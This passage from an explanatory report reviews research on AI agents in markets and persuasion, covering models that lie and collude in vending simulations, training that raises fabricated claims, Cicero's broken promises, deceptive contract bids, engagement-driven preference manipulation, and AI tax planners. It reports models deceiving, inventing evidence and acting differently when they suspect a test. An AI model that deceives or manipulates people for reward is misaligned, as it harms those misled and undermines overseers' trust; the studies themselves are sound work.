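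The most profitable model in the table did not lie. GPT-5.5 earned less than Opus 4.7 when each ran a machine alone but beat it in direct competition. But individual lies clearly brought lower prices, and the models differ in many ways besides honesty. Opus 4.8, for instance, paid roughly twice as much for its stock as Opus 4.7 did. Some of that difference may be because it didn't bluff, but it also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, which has nothing to do with its own honesty. To measure how much lying adds to profit, a researcher would have to run the same model with and without an effective ban on lying.

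### What a simulated shop can show

Andon Labs runs each model only five or six times, perhaps partly because a year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in fees. With so few runs, the average balances are uncertain. The company gives a margin of error for Opus 5 of $2,094 either way, so the model's $245 lead over Opus 4.7 means little. Rare conduct is even harder to measure. A model that joined cartels in half of its games would still have a 6% chance of joining none in four games. The thirty rejections are therefore better evidence that Opus 5.5 avoids cartels than its four games without one. The two models also faced different competitors, and one of Opus 5's proposed a price floor. Andon Labs has described the results as observations and not a firm basis for ranking the models' reliability.

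The instruction to maximise money cannot alone explain the lies, because GPT-6 Astra also received a goal of this kind and did not lie. Different instructions might well have prevented many of the lies, though. A model told that only its balance counts might be treating the shop as a game like Diplomacy, where bluffing wrongs nobody because every player has agreed to a game that allows it. But the instructions present the job as running a business for a company, and real owners give their managers profit targets without expecting them to cheat customers.

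The models had no training in the vending business, so their behaviour there isn't evidence that they learnt to deceive in it by trial and error. The trading agents of Tsaknaki and colleagues, by contrast, learnt manipulation through the reward itself. Andon Labs suspects that earlier training rewarded similar behaviour in the models, but the tests can't confirm this because they cover only the finished model.

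The most serious objection is that the models may know they are in a simulation. In Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the AI ethicist Henry Shevlin says that current models have a good grasp of their situation, including when someone is testing them. Fable 5's reasoning supports this, as it wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If a model believes its customers aren't real, its conduct may be poor evidence of how it would treat real ones.

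Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because it was "probably against the rules", and it speculated about penalties the designers might have programmed in. The tests may therefore overstate misconduct in some runs and understate it in others, and researchers cannot correct for the bias without knowing its direction.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts that the models knew they were in a simulation but doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results. According to Inc. Russia, he argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, whereas nobody has established that current models can. A model that lies because it thinks it is in a game is safe only if it never mistakes a real shop for one. This is a good reason not to ignore the lies, but it doesn't show how often models would lie in real trade.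 Finding that out requires observing them as they deal with real people.

Such trials have begun on a small scale. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* now has models invent businesses and compete for real profits. Several of those businesses have made four sales or fewer, and one that prints same-day funeral programmes has lost $503 on two sales. This is still too little trade to tell whether the models are more honest when the money is real.

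## Agents trained to win votes, attention and negotiations

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) went further than the vending-machine tests by training language models directly on an audience's approval and measuring whether honesty suffered. They used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Learning from a simulated audience

Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Its instructions were to be persuasive while staying faithful to the source. It wrote two messages for each source, and 20 simulated people each picked the one they preferred. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated all 20 from short biographies, such as that of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

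El and Zou used two training methods. The simpler one discarded the losing message and trained the model to reproduce the winning message and the reasoning the model had written before it. The second also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The vote takes the place of a reward in both methods, though neither estimates future rewards as Q-learning does.

Suppose 5% of a model's speeches contain an invented statistic, and a speech with one beats a speech without one 60% of the time. In random pairs, exactly one speech has an invented statistic 9.5% of the time, and both do 0.25% of the time. The share of winning speeches with an invented statistic is then 0.6 × 9.5% + 0.25%, or 5.95%. A model that learns to write like the winners will invent statistics about a fifth more often, even though nobody asked it to. The audience saw the messages but not the sources, so it could not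 penalise false figures.

El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new sources per task. Each model competed against its own untrained version, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o then checked the messages for misrepresentation in sales and for disinformation in the other two tasks. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | Model | Harmful before training | Trained on winners: win rate | Trained on winners: harmful | Winners and comments: win rate | Winners and comments: harmful |
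|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 50.1 | 1.43 | 50.5 | 1.27 |
| Sales | Llama | 2.28 | 56.3 | 2.41 | 55.9 | 2.60 |
| Elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 52.4 | 6.97 | 53.0 | 7.23 |
| Elections | Llama | 5.08 | 54.2 | 6.41 | 54.9 | 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 55.4 | 3.97 | 57.5 | 4.79 |
| Social media | Llama | 7.78 | 52.8 | 6.64 | 52.4 | 5.53 |

The relative increases look large because most of the starting rates are low. When Qwen trained on winning speeches, its rate of election disinformation rose by 22%, or about 13 more speeches in every 1,000. With 1,024 speeches per version, chance alone could produce a difference that small in a single run, but the rate rose in all four election runs. Qwen's rate of social media disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, which is too much to attribute to chance. Llama's social media rate fell while its posts became more popular,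 but it was still higher than Qwen's.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off between success and honesty look clearer than it was. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. The abstract's sales figures likewise come from two different Llama runs. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly any more successful.

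The amount of harm measured also depends on how harm is defined. The disinformation check flagged any number not in the source. It caught a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said "at least 78". It would also have flagged a correct statistic that the model remembered, and missed a false promise with no figures in it. El and Zou counted populist language as a harm too, because it oversimplifies issues and sets groups against each other. Qwen's rate of populist language rose from 26.7% to 30.0% with the simpler method. One speech that had praised a candidate as a defender of the Constitution came to accuse the "radical progressive left" of assaulting it, which many voters would consider ordinary campaigning.

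El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by averages of 18% and 19% in relative terms, but the average change in election disinformation was zero. The rise in invented election figures may therefore depend on the audience.

They also asked real people to choose between pitches by the trained and untrained versions of Llama. The 38 people who passed the attention checks preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its win rate with the simulated audience. This is decent evidence that a model can learn to please real customers by training on simulated ones. But the test covered only one model's sales pitches, and it didn't measure whether people would have noticed or minded a false claim.

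When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models in the same way, the company's system rejected the election material but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Much larger experiments have measured persuasion in real people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a policy before and after. The researchers used a language model, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of the models' claims.

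The researchers tried two ways of making Llama models more persuasive. In the first, the models learnt to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. In the second, a separate model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would shift the person's opinion, and the chatbot sent the one predicted to shift it most. This is the best-of-n method described earlier, with predicted persuasion as the score.

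| Method | Change in persuasion (percentage points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect | +2.32 | −2.22 |

Choosing replies by their predicted effect made a small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was far bigger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the earlier version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed the model's training in ways that outsiders cannot see, so this comparison does not establish that training for persuasion caused the drop.

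Hackenburg and colleagues trace both effects to the number of claims a model makes. The most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when given this instruction, compared with fewer than 10 under others, and the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But when the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion. If so, a campaign could check its chatbot's claims and remove the false ones without losing many votes.

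In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used full reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor sent three messages to a simulated juror, which reported a probability of conviction after each one. The main reward was the rise in that probability.

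When the juror began at 10%, the smaller model brought the final probability to 59% before training and 96% after 100 training steps. The number of claims it invented as evidence rose from about one per case to more than six. It also pressed the juror harder, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". The model fabricated less when the juror began at 50%, perhaps because the true evidence was more often enough to persuade. This behaviour also appeared in two tasks outside the training, selling a house and giving nutritional advice.

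Fabrication was among the strategies most closely associated with a large shift in the juror's belief, which seems to conflict with the finding from the British experiments. But a chatbot discussing immigration or the health service can always find another true fact, whereas a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence runs out. Logical argument was also associated with success in the courtroom, and the reward did not distinguish it from fabrication.

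Wei and colleagues then asked the models whether their own invented claims were true. Trained models accepted the claims more often than untrained ones, and more often still when asked in the middle of the trial, so some of the fabrication may be error rather than lying. But a model taught to recognise fabrications almost perfectly still used forbidden strategies nearly as often. Listing those strategies in the instructions helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on, even though the model's written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the ban.

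Deducting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy worked better. It cut their number by more than half, mostly by reducing coercion, while invention and distortion were harder to remove. Persuasion still improved, but only by about a quarter. The same Qwen model supplied the penalties and checked the results, so part of the drop in forbidden strategies could come from learning what that model fails to detect. Qwen also played the juror, and no people took part. The persuasive skill may not depend on one listener, though. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small Llama model trained against one simulated listener also became more persuasive to others.

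Real audiences can punish fabrication only if they notice it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours. The models were told to provide information but had no extra training in persuasion. They shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' typing speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it no longer outperformed debaters who had since received coaching.

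Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up". An agent rewarded for such an audience's approval would incur hardly any penalty for inventing things.

Five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In another part of the study, a model persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A campaign would gain most from conversations held shortly before people vote, when there is least time to correct a false claim.

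### A recommender that changes its users

A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos a person sees, can influence people without stating anything false. If it is rewarded for long-term engagement, it can increase its reward by making its users easier to engage. Evans and Kasirzadeh described this incentive in 2021. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to measure and limit the resulting changes in users' preferences.

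A two-day example shows the incentive. Today, a user would watch a cookery video for 10 minutes or an angry political video for 6. The cookery video doesn't change the user's tastes, but the angry one gives them a taste for more, so they would watch another angry video for 18 minutes tomorrow.

| Shown on both days | Day 1 | Day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Angry politics | 6 | 18 | 24 |

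A recommender that maximises only today's minutes shows cookery. One that maximises the total over both days shows politics, because that loses 4 minutes today but gains 8 tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9, politics still scores higher, at 22.2 to 19. Nobody needs to program the recommender to manipulate users, because changing their tastes increases its reward.

Carroll and colleagues compare the user's engagement with what it would have been under "safe" preferences, meaning preferences that the designers are willing to trust. In simplified form, the distance is

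D = Σ [engagement under the changed preferences − engagement under the safe preferences]

where both terms refer to the items the user actually chose. If the safe preferences are simply the user's original ones, the political videos would have earned 6 minutes on each day. D is then (6 − 6) + (18 − 6), or 12. Deducting it from the total leaves 12 for politics and 20 for cookery, so the recommender has no reason to change the user's tastes.

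The result depends on which preferences are treated as safe. People's tastes change anyway, and a rule that holds them to their original ones would penalise a recommender for introducing somebody to jazz. Carroll and colleagues therefore also consider how tastes would develop if the recommendations were random. If this user would then have come to watch angry videos for 15 minutes on the second day, with no change in their taste for cookery, D falls to 3 and politics wins again, by 21 to 20.

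Designers also need to predict these changes before they release a recommender. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to predict them from records of what users had seen and chosen, and tested it on simulated users. Reinforcement learning drove the users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender optimised only for the next click did the same to a lesser degree, so shortening the horizon does not fully solve the problem. The penalised version avoided the manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

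The simulation shows that the incentive can work if users' tastes respond as assumed. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice. Companies use reinforcement learning in recommenders, as YouTube's use of watch time illustrates. But a change in what people watch is weak evidence of manipulation, because the news and their friends also affect what they watch.

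### Cicero's promises

In a negotiation, an agent's success depends on particular people believing its promises. Cicero, Meta's 2022 agent, played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players send one another private messages before they move. The Diplomacy agents described earlier could not send messages. A planning program predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, and chose Cicero's moves. A language model trained on human games then wrote messages to fit the planned moves.

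Meta's researchers tried to make these messages honest. They trained the language model on a "truthful" subset of the human games and taught it to write messages that matched Cicero's planned moves. They called Cicero "largely honest and helpful", and one of them said it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. Cicero also played well enough to beat human experts.

The survey *AI Deception* disputes the claim that Cicero was honest, using Meta's own game records. In one game Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England to help if anyone invaded there, and once England believed this, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero could break other promises because its plans changed after it made them, but it planned this attack before it made the promise to England. In another game it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement,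 and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it first.

In a third case, Cicero gave a false excuse that was unrelated to strategy on the board. Its computers failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Training messages to match planned moves could not have prevented this, because the excuse was not about moves. The language model had learnt from people, for whom this is an ordinary excuse.

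The examples refute the claim that Cicero never deceived an ally on purpose, if planning one thing and then promising another counts as doing so on purpose. They are weaker evidence on whether it was "largely" honest, because the survey offers only selected cases. Settling that would require counting the promises Cicero kept and broke across all its games, preferably alongside the same count for human players.

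Cicero's defenders can say that its opponents had agreed to a game that permits lying, and nobody accuses the poker program Pluribus of wrongdoing for bluffing. This is a good defence of the attack on England. It is a weaker defence of Cicero's mention of a girlfriend, since players who agree to be misled about armies have not obviously agreed to be misled about whether they are talking to a person. Meta also described its agent as an honest negotiator, so Cicero's false promises fell short of the company's own aim even if the game allowed them.

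### Bidding for contracts

A bidder for a contract cannot excuse deception as part of a game, because the client has not agreed to be deceived. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compete for 50 simulated contracts. Each bidder had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and timetable. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only the bidders' statements, and the auditor, which could compare those statements with the profiles.

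After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The paper calls this evolution, but it was a single revision and did not retrain the model. The neutral version gave the agent no guidance about honesty, while others steered it towards honesty or deception.

Where the original instructions did not mention deception, the models' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48% after the revision. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition pushes agents towards deceit, but the agents had already told at least one falsehood in 84–94% of sessions before they revised anything, and this rose only to 90–98%. The share of turns containing a deception rose more clearly, from 64% to 78% for GPT-5.

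More lying cannot explain all of the extra wins. When the instructions allowed deception, the Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, while its average number of deceptive claims per session fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82. The model had evidently learnt either to tell better lies or something else about writing a winning bid, but the experiment cannot show which.

The agents' written reflections are stronger evidence of deliberate deception than the counts. In the neutral version, Gemini explicitly chose deception 80% of the time and Qwen 60%. When Ying and colleagues asked agents to assess their own statements, those in the neutral version recognised every deception the auditor had found. Agents steered towards deception missed about 30% of theirs and sometimes described them as strategic necessities. The Old Bailey models also became worse at recognising their own inventions, but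 through training rather than steering.

The paper's claim that deception beats honesty is weaker than its title suggests. Agents steered towards honesty often won too, and Gemini won every contest that way. Under the same guidance, however, Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four in the neutral version, although they made them in fewer turns. By Ying and colleagues' own definition, this figure counts deceptive claims, yet they interpret the increase as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. The experiment therefore has no truly honest agent whose success can be compared with that of the deceptive ones.

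Deceptive strategies transferred better to new contracts. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won all its contests after deceptive guidance and two-thirds after honest guidance, a difference of about three scenarios. The paper's phrase "evolutionarily stable" implies that deception would remain the best strategy over many rounds, but one revision cannot show this. The client also could not ask for references, and no bidder had to deliver the promised work before bidding again.

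## Agents that design taxes and redistribution

The agents described so far compete under rules that somebody else made, but a learning agent can also set rules for others. Choosing such rules is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good overall result. When an agent sets taxes, whoever writes its reward function decides what counts as a good society.

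### Workers and a planner that learn together

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a small simulated economy built at the software company Salesforce. Four workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each house earns its builder 11.3 to 22.2 coins, depending on skill. Without taxes, the least skilled workers learnt to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled one bought them and built houses.

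Each worker maximises its own utility:

u = (x^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − l

Here x is the worker's coins, l is the labour it has done so far, and η determines how quickly extra coins lose their value. At η = 0.5, a house that earns 21 coins adds 2 units of utility for a worker with 100 coins but only about 1 for a worker with 400. If building it takes 1.5 units of labour, only the poorer worker will build. If a 50% tax were imposed and the worker got back a quarter of what it paid, the house would add only about 1.3 units for the poorer worker, so it wouldn't build either.

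The planner is a second learner. At the start of each of ten tax years, it sets a rate between 0 and 100% for each of seven income brackets. Every worker faces the same rates, and the revenue is shared equally. The planner can observe incomes and trades but not skill or effort. Its reward is the change in social welfare, which Zheng and colleagues defined as

social welfare = equality × productivity

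Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, rescaled to run from 0 (one worker owns everything) to 1 (all workers own the same amount).

The planner and the workers learn at the same time, so high random taxes early in training could teach workers that working is never worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the cap on the planner's tax rates from 10% to 100%.

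### Choosing what to maximise

Suppose that three tax policies would leave four workers with these coins:

| Policy | Workers' coins | Total | Equality × productivity | Poorest worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10, 20, 30, 140 | 200 | 67 | 10 |
| Moderate tax | 25, 30, 35, 80 | 170 | 113 | 25 |
| Steep tax | 27, 28, 29, 30 | 114 | 111 | 27 |

A planner that maximised total coins would choose no tax, and one that maximised equality × productivity would choose the moderate tax. One that maximised only the outcome for the worst-off, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, would choose the steep tax. People have argued for centuries about which of these goals to pursue, and training cannot settle the question, because the planner needs a reward before it can learn.

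The product of equality and productivity sounds like a neutral compromise, but it takes a definite side. Multiplied out for four workers, from poorest to richest, it equals

2x₁ + 1.33x₂ + 0.67x₃ + 0x₄

An extra coin for the richest worker therefore adds nothing to the score. That worker affects it only by paying tax and buying from the others. Many people would reject that weighting if they saw it written out. The score also leaves out labour, so two economies with the same coins get the same score even if people in one work twice as hard.

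Labels can also hide such choices. In a revised version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) also trained planners on an objective they call utilitarian. Utilitarians ordinarily count everyone's utility equally, but this objective gives more weight to workers with lower pre-tax incomes.

Zheng and colleagues point out that their method works with any welfare function. This helps a government compare the taxes that follow from different values, but the government could also pick the function that produces the taxes it already wanted.

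### The gain over an economist's formula

The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It sets the tax rate at income z to

τ(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + αe)

G is the weight society gives to extra money for people earning more than z. The term α describes how incomes are distributed around z, and the elasticity e measures how strongly people's incomes respond to the tax rate.

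In the 2020 simulations, the learnt taxes scored 16% higher than Saez's formula on the product of equality and productivity. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. They did better than the Saez taxes partly because, under the Saez taxes, the most skilled worker gathered more of its own materials and bought less from the others, which lowered their incomes.

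The size of the gain depends on how well the researchers tuned Saez's formula. In the revised version, a standard regression put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. If 1 − G is 0.6 and α is 1.5, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31%, while an elasticity of 3 gives 12%. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch between the two elasticities to trade between workers, which the formula ignores. The 2020 comparison used a regression estimate and found a gain of 16%. With the best-performing elasticity, the gain was 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. Changes to the training may explain some of the difference, but the 2020 result probably overstated the planner's advantage.

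The planner was also trained to maximise equality × productivity, which the Saez formula was not designed to do. With ten workers, a simplified version of the US federal income tax often scored higher on this measure than the Saez taxes. In one of six scenarios, the planner's lead over the simplified US tax was not statistically significant. The strongest evidence for the method comes from a simple economy without trade, where economic theory gives the correct taxes and the planner found almost the same ones.

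### How workers learnt to pay less tax

The workers also found a way to reduce their tax bills. They earned a lot in one year and little in the next, instead of earning a steady income. This pays off when the rate falls as income rises, as these totals for two years show:

| Tax schedule | Earn 100, then 0 | Earn 50 twice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the first 50, 20% on the rest | 35 | 50 |
| 20% on the first 50, 50% on the rest | 35 | 20 |

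Under the first schedule, a worker saves 15 in tax by bunching its income. The four workers share the revenue equally, so each gets back 3.75 less. The worker therefore gains 11.25 overall, at the expense of the other three. Under the second schedule, steady earnings are taxed less. Zheng and colleagues saw bunching under both the Saez taxes and the planner's, which had lower rates in some higher brackets, but not under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income.

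The workers avoided tax without being told to. Their reward depended on the coins they accumulated, so a year without income did not hurt them if their total was higher, and no rule in the simulation required steady earnings. Whether they breached a norm depends on whether taxpayers must only pay what the tax schedule requires or must also respect its purpose, which is the question that norm avoidance raises.

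The planner scored well despite this behaviour, but it could not close the loophole directly because it could only change tax rates. A real legislature could instead tax a worker's average income over several years. The limits that designers place on a planner's actions therefore restrict which remedies it can find.

### Testing the taxes on people

Zheng and colleagues then recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants played five-minute versions of the game in groups of four, under no taxes, the US schedule, the Saez taxes and a fixed schedule taken from the planner. They were paid more for achieving higher utility. Zheng and colleagues did not retrain the planner but divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three, because people earned less in the game than the simulated workers.

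In the first 51 games analysed, the planner's schedule did about as well as the Saez taxes on equality × productivity, and its lead was statistically significant only when compared with having no taxes. The 16% advantage therefore did not appear with human players, although these games used a fixed schedule rather than the full planner that had achieved it. In a second set of 60 games, the planner's schedule did significantly better than all three alternatives on another measure, the sum of players' utilities with more weight given to players with fewer coins.

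The researchers excluded 14 games in which players produced fewer than 1,000 coins in total, mostly to remove games disrupted by bad connections or inactive players. But productivity is part of the score, so if a tax discouraged people so much that they stopped working, the exclusion could have hidden the tax's worst results.

People also often blocked others' access to materials or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learnt to do. This may be partly because the human version had no trading, as the researchers could not build a usable interface for it. Someone who cannot sell stone to a rival has less reason to let that rival build. The experiment therefore changed the economy as well as the players, and it gives little idea of how people would respond to these taxes in a real job. The 2021 version reports only simulations.

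### Larger simulations

Later researchers have simulated many more taxpayers. Rawat describes work by Mi and colleagues (2025) with 1,000 households in TaxAI, a simulation in which households and a government both learn. The learnt taxes produced four times the income per person of the Saez taxes, and 19 times that of the 2022 US federal schedule. These gains are hard to believe as a forecast for the United States, and are better evidence that simulated results can depend heavily on how the simulator works. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) extends TaxAI with a universal basic income, which the government learns together with its tax rates.

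Other studies use a language model as the planner, with mixed results. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, including Saez's. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a Saez schedule outperformed the language model when the simulated workers were purely rational. The Saez calculation had an advantage because it started from the language model's own solution, but a simple search over possible rates also produced 10% more social welfare than the language model in one test.

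A planner might do better if it knew more about the people it taxes. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) trains a planner to infer traits it cannot observe. This could make its predictions more accurate, but citizens may object to a tax authority that guesses what they have not disclosed. Zheng and colleagues had warned that richer data could lead to individual tax rates, and called for debate before anyone introduces them.

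### A rule trained to win votes

Researchers at DeepMind tried to avoid choosing a welfare function by letting people vote. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used a ten-round investment game for four players. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three all receive the same amount, which is 10 or less. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players.

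If the rule divides the fund equally, a player who contributes one coin gets back only 0.4. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each player gains more by keeping their own coins and living off the others. Koster and colleagues compared the learnt rule with equal division and two other rules from political philosophy. Suppose a rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins, and three poor players each contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2, and the three rules pay out as follows:

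| Payment depends on | Rich player | Each poor player | Votes for the learnt rule against this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal shares) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66.2% |
| Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 | 60.8% |
| Share of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54.5% |

The liberal egalitarian rule, in the bottom row, rewards effort and ignores starting wealth, but it gives the rich player little reason to contribute. If the poor players contribute everything, a rich player who does the same ends the round with 8.8 coins, while one who contributes nothing keeps 10.

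Training a rule directly on people would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players from the records of more than 4,000 participants in pilot games. A neural network learnt to predict each player's next contribution from the game so far. A separate formula predicted votes:

P(vote for A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d))

Here d is how much more the player received over the whole game under rule A than under rule B, divided by the number of coins they were given each round. When d is 1, the formula gives an 80% chance that the player votes for A. The reinforcement learning agent then adjusted its rule to win as many votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule. The researchers tested the resulting rule on people, added the new data to the simulation and repeated the process.

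The learnt rule also paid people according to the share of their coins they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. This compensated poorer players for their disadvantage and punished those who relied on other people's contributions. In the final tests, 2,508 people played under the learnt rule and one of the rules in the table, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

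The learnt rule did better than the liberal egalitarian rule overall, but it won fewer than half the votes where inequality was greatest. In the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), it received 162 of 372 votes (43.5%) when the poor players were given 2 coins each. The main text combines this case with the next most unequal one, which raises the learnt rule's share to 47.4%, and finds no reliable difference between the rules.

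The learnt rule did better against human designers. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The learnt rule won about 63% of the votes, partly because the referees rewarded poor players too little for large contributions. However, the referees had practised on only three games, while the agent had trained on millions.

### Three poor players and one rich one

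A rule trained to win votes could take from the rich player and pay the other three. To test whether human data mattered, Koster and colleagues trained a second rule with the same objective on simulated players who rationally pursued their own returns. When wealth was unequal, this rule neglected the rich player. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Of 736 participants, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on human data. Training on simulated players who responded differently from people thus produced a less popular policy. This counts against relying on the AI Economist's taxes, since its workers were also rational maximisers.

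The rich players had protection because the others needed their coins, not because voting protects minorities. A poor minority with nothing to withhold would have no such leverage, and the agent could win more votes by giving that group's share to everyone else.

The voting formula also gives the agent no reason to protect them, because it depends only on each player's own payout. That was a reasonable approximation, since the best predictor of real votes was which rule players thought would be better for them personally. But one more coin changes d five times as much for a player who receives 2 coins a round as for one who receives 10. Poor players' votes therefore took the fewest coins to win, which may have helped to make the learnt rule egalitarian.

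The experiment also gave outvoted players a chance of getting the rule they preferred, which they usually wouldn't have in a real majority election. If three players voted for one rule and one for the other, the group had a 75% chance of playing the final rounds under the first rule and a 25% chance of playing them under the second.

Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They argue that the problem is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged are the majority, as in real income distributions. They add that designers could put fairness requirements or protections for particular groups into the objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments. This might work, but somebody would have to decide whom to protect and how strongly. People disagree about that too, so even with a vote, somebody still has to choose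 values beforehand.

### Approval in a game and consent to be governed

Winning a vote in the investment game is weak evidence that people would accept a rule as law. The participants had agreed to a game of 20 to 30 minutes that paid at most £8, and they could leave. They received their wealth at random, so nobody could claim to have earned it. They could choose only between two rules selected by the researchers, and had to work out from their payments how each one worked. A citizen has much more at stake, cannot easily leave, and may want to propose a different rule or campaign for repeal.

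Koster and colleagues reject the idea of "AI government" and present their method as a way to develop policies, which elected representatives would then decide whether to adopt. They also argue that people keep some control by choosing the rules that the learnt one competes against. This is true, but researchers or officials would choose those rules, not voters. An official who wanted a particular policy to win could match it against unpopular rivals.

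Zheng and colleagues are similarly cautious, calling their taxes "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". They warn that someone could use a future version to increase inequality and hide the decision behind an AI system's results. They had two outside experts review the ethical risks, and they recommend that any policy based on such simulations use code that others can inspect.

If the code were open, a critic could find the welfare function and object to the zero weight on the richest worker's coins, but the code would not show them why a particular rate is high. The planner in the revised version set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on incomes just below and just above that range. The rates also depended on which workers lived near the resources. Zheng and colleagues write that the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of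 these taxes, and see the differences as a sign that the planner adapts well. That would probably not satisfy a taxpayer who asks why their neighbour pays a lower rate.

The rule from the investment game is easier to defend in public. Koster and colleagues gave the agent no memory and made it treat players identically whatever their position in the game, so a simple chart can show how it divides the fund. A legislature could debate, amend and vote on that chart. The planner's taxes would be harder to amend, because changing one rate could alter how people work and trade, and the other rates might no longer suit the new behaviour.

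## Penalties and constraints in the agent's objective

The researchers who trained agents to set taxes wrote their values into the reward, and engineers can do the same with a norm. This is the obvious remedy if norm-breaking strategies score well because the objective doesn't penalize them, as described by the unethical optimization principle. An engineer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each breach, limit how often the agent may commit one, or have it rank policies by their breaches first and by profit only when breaches are equal.

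### When a breach still pays

The simplest design subtracts a penalty from the reward:

R′ = R − w · c

Here c counts the breaches or measures their seriousness, and the weight w sets the penalty for each one. A breach can still be profitable, as with the shop's forbidden sales tactic. If breaking a rule earns a trading agent 100 and carries a 10% chance of a fine of 500, the agent gains 50 on average. The breach becomes unprofitable only if the fine exceeds 100 / 0.1 = 1,000 or the chance of being caught exceeds 20%.

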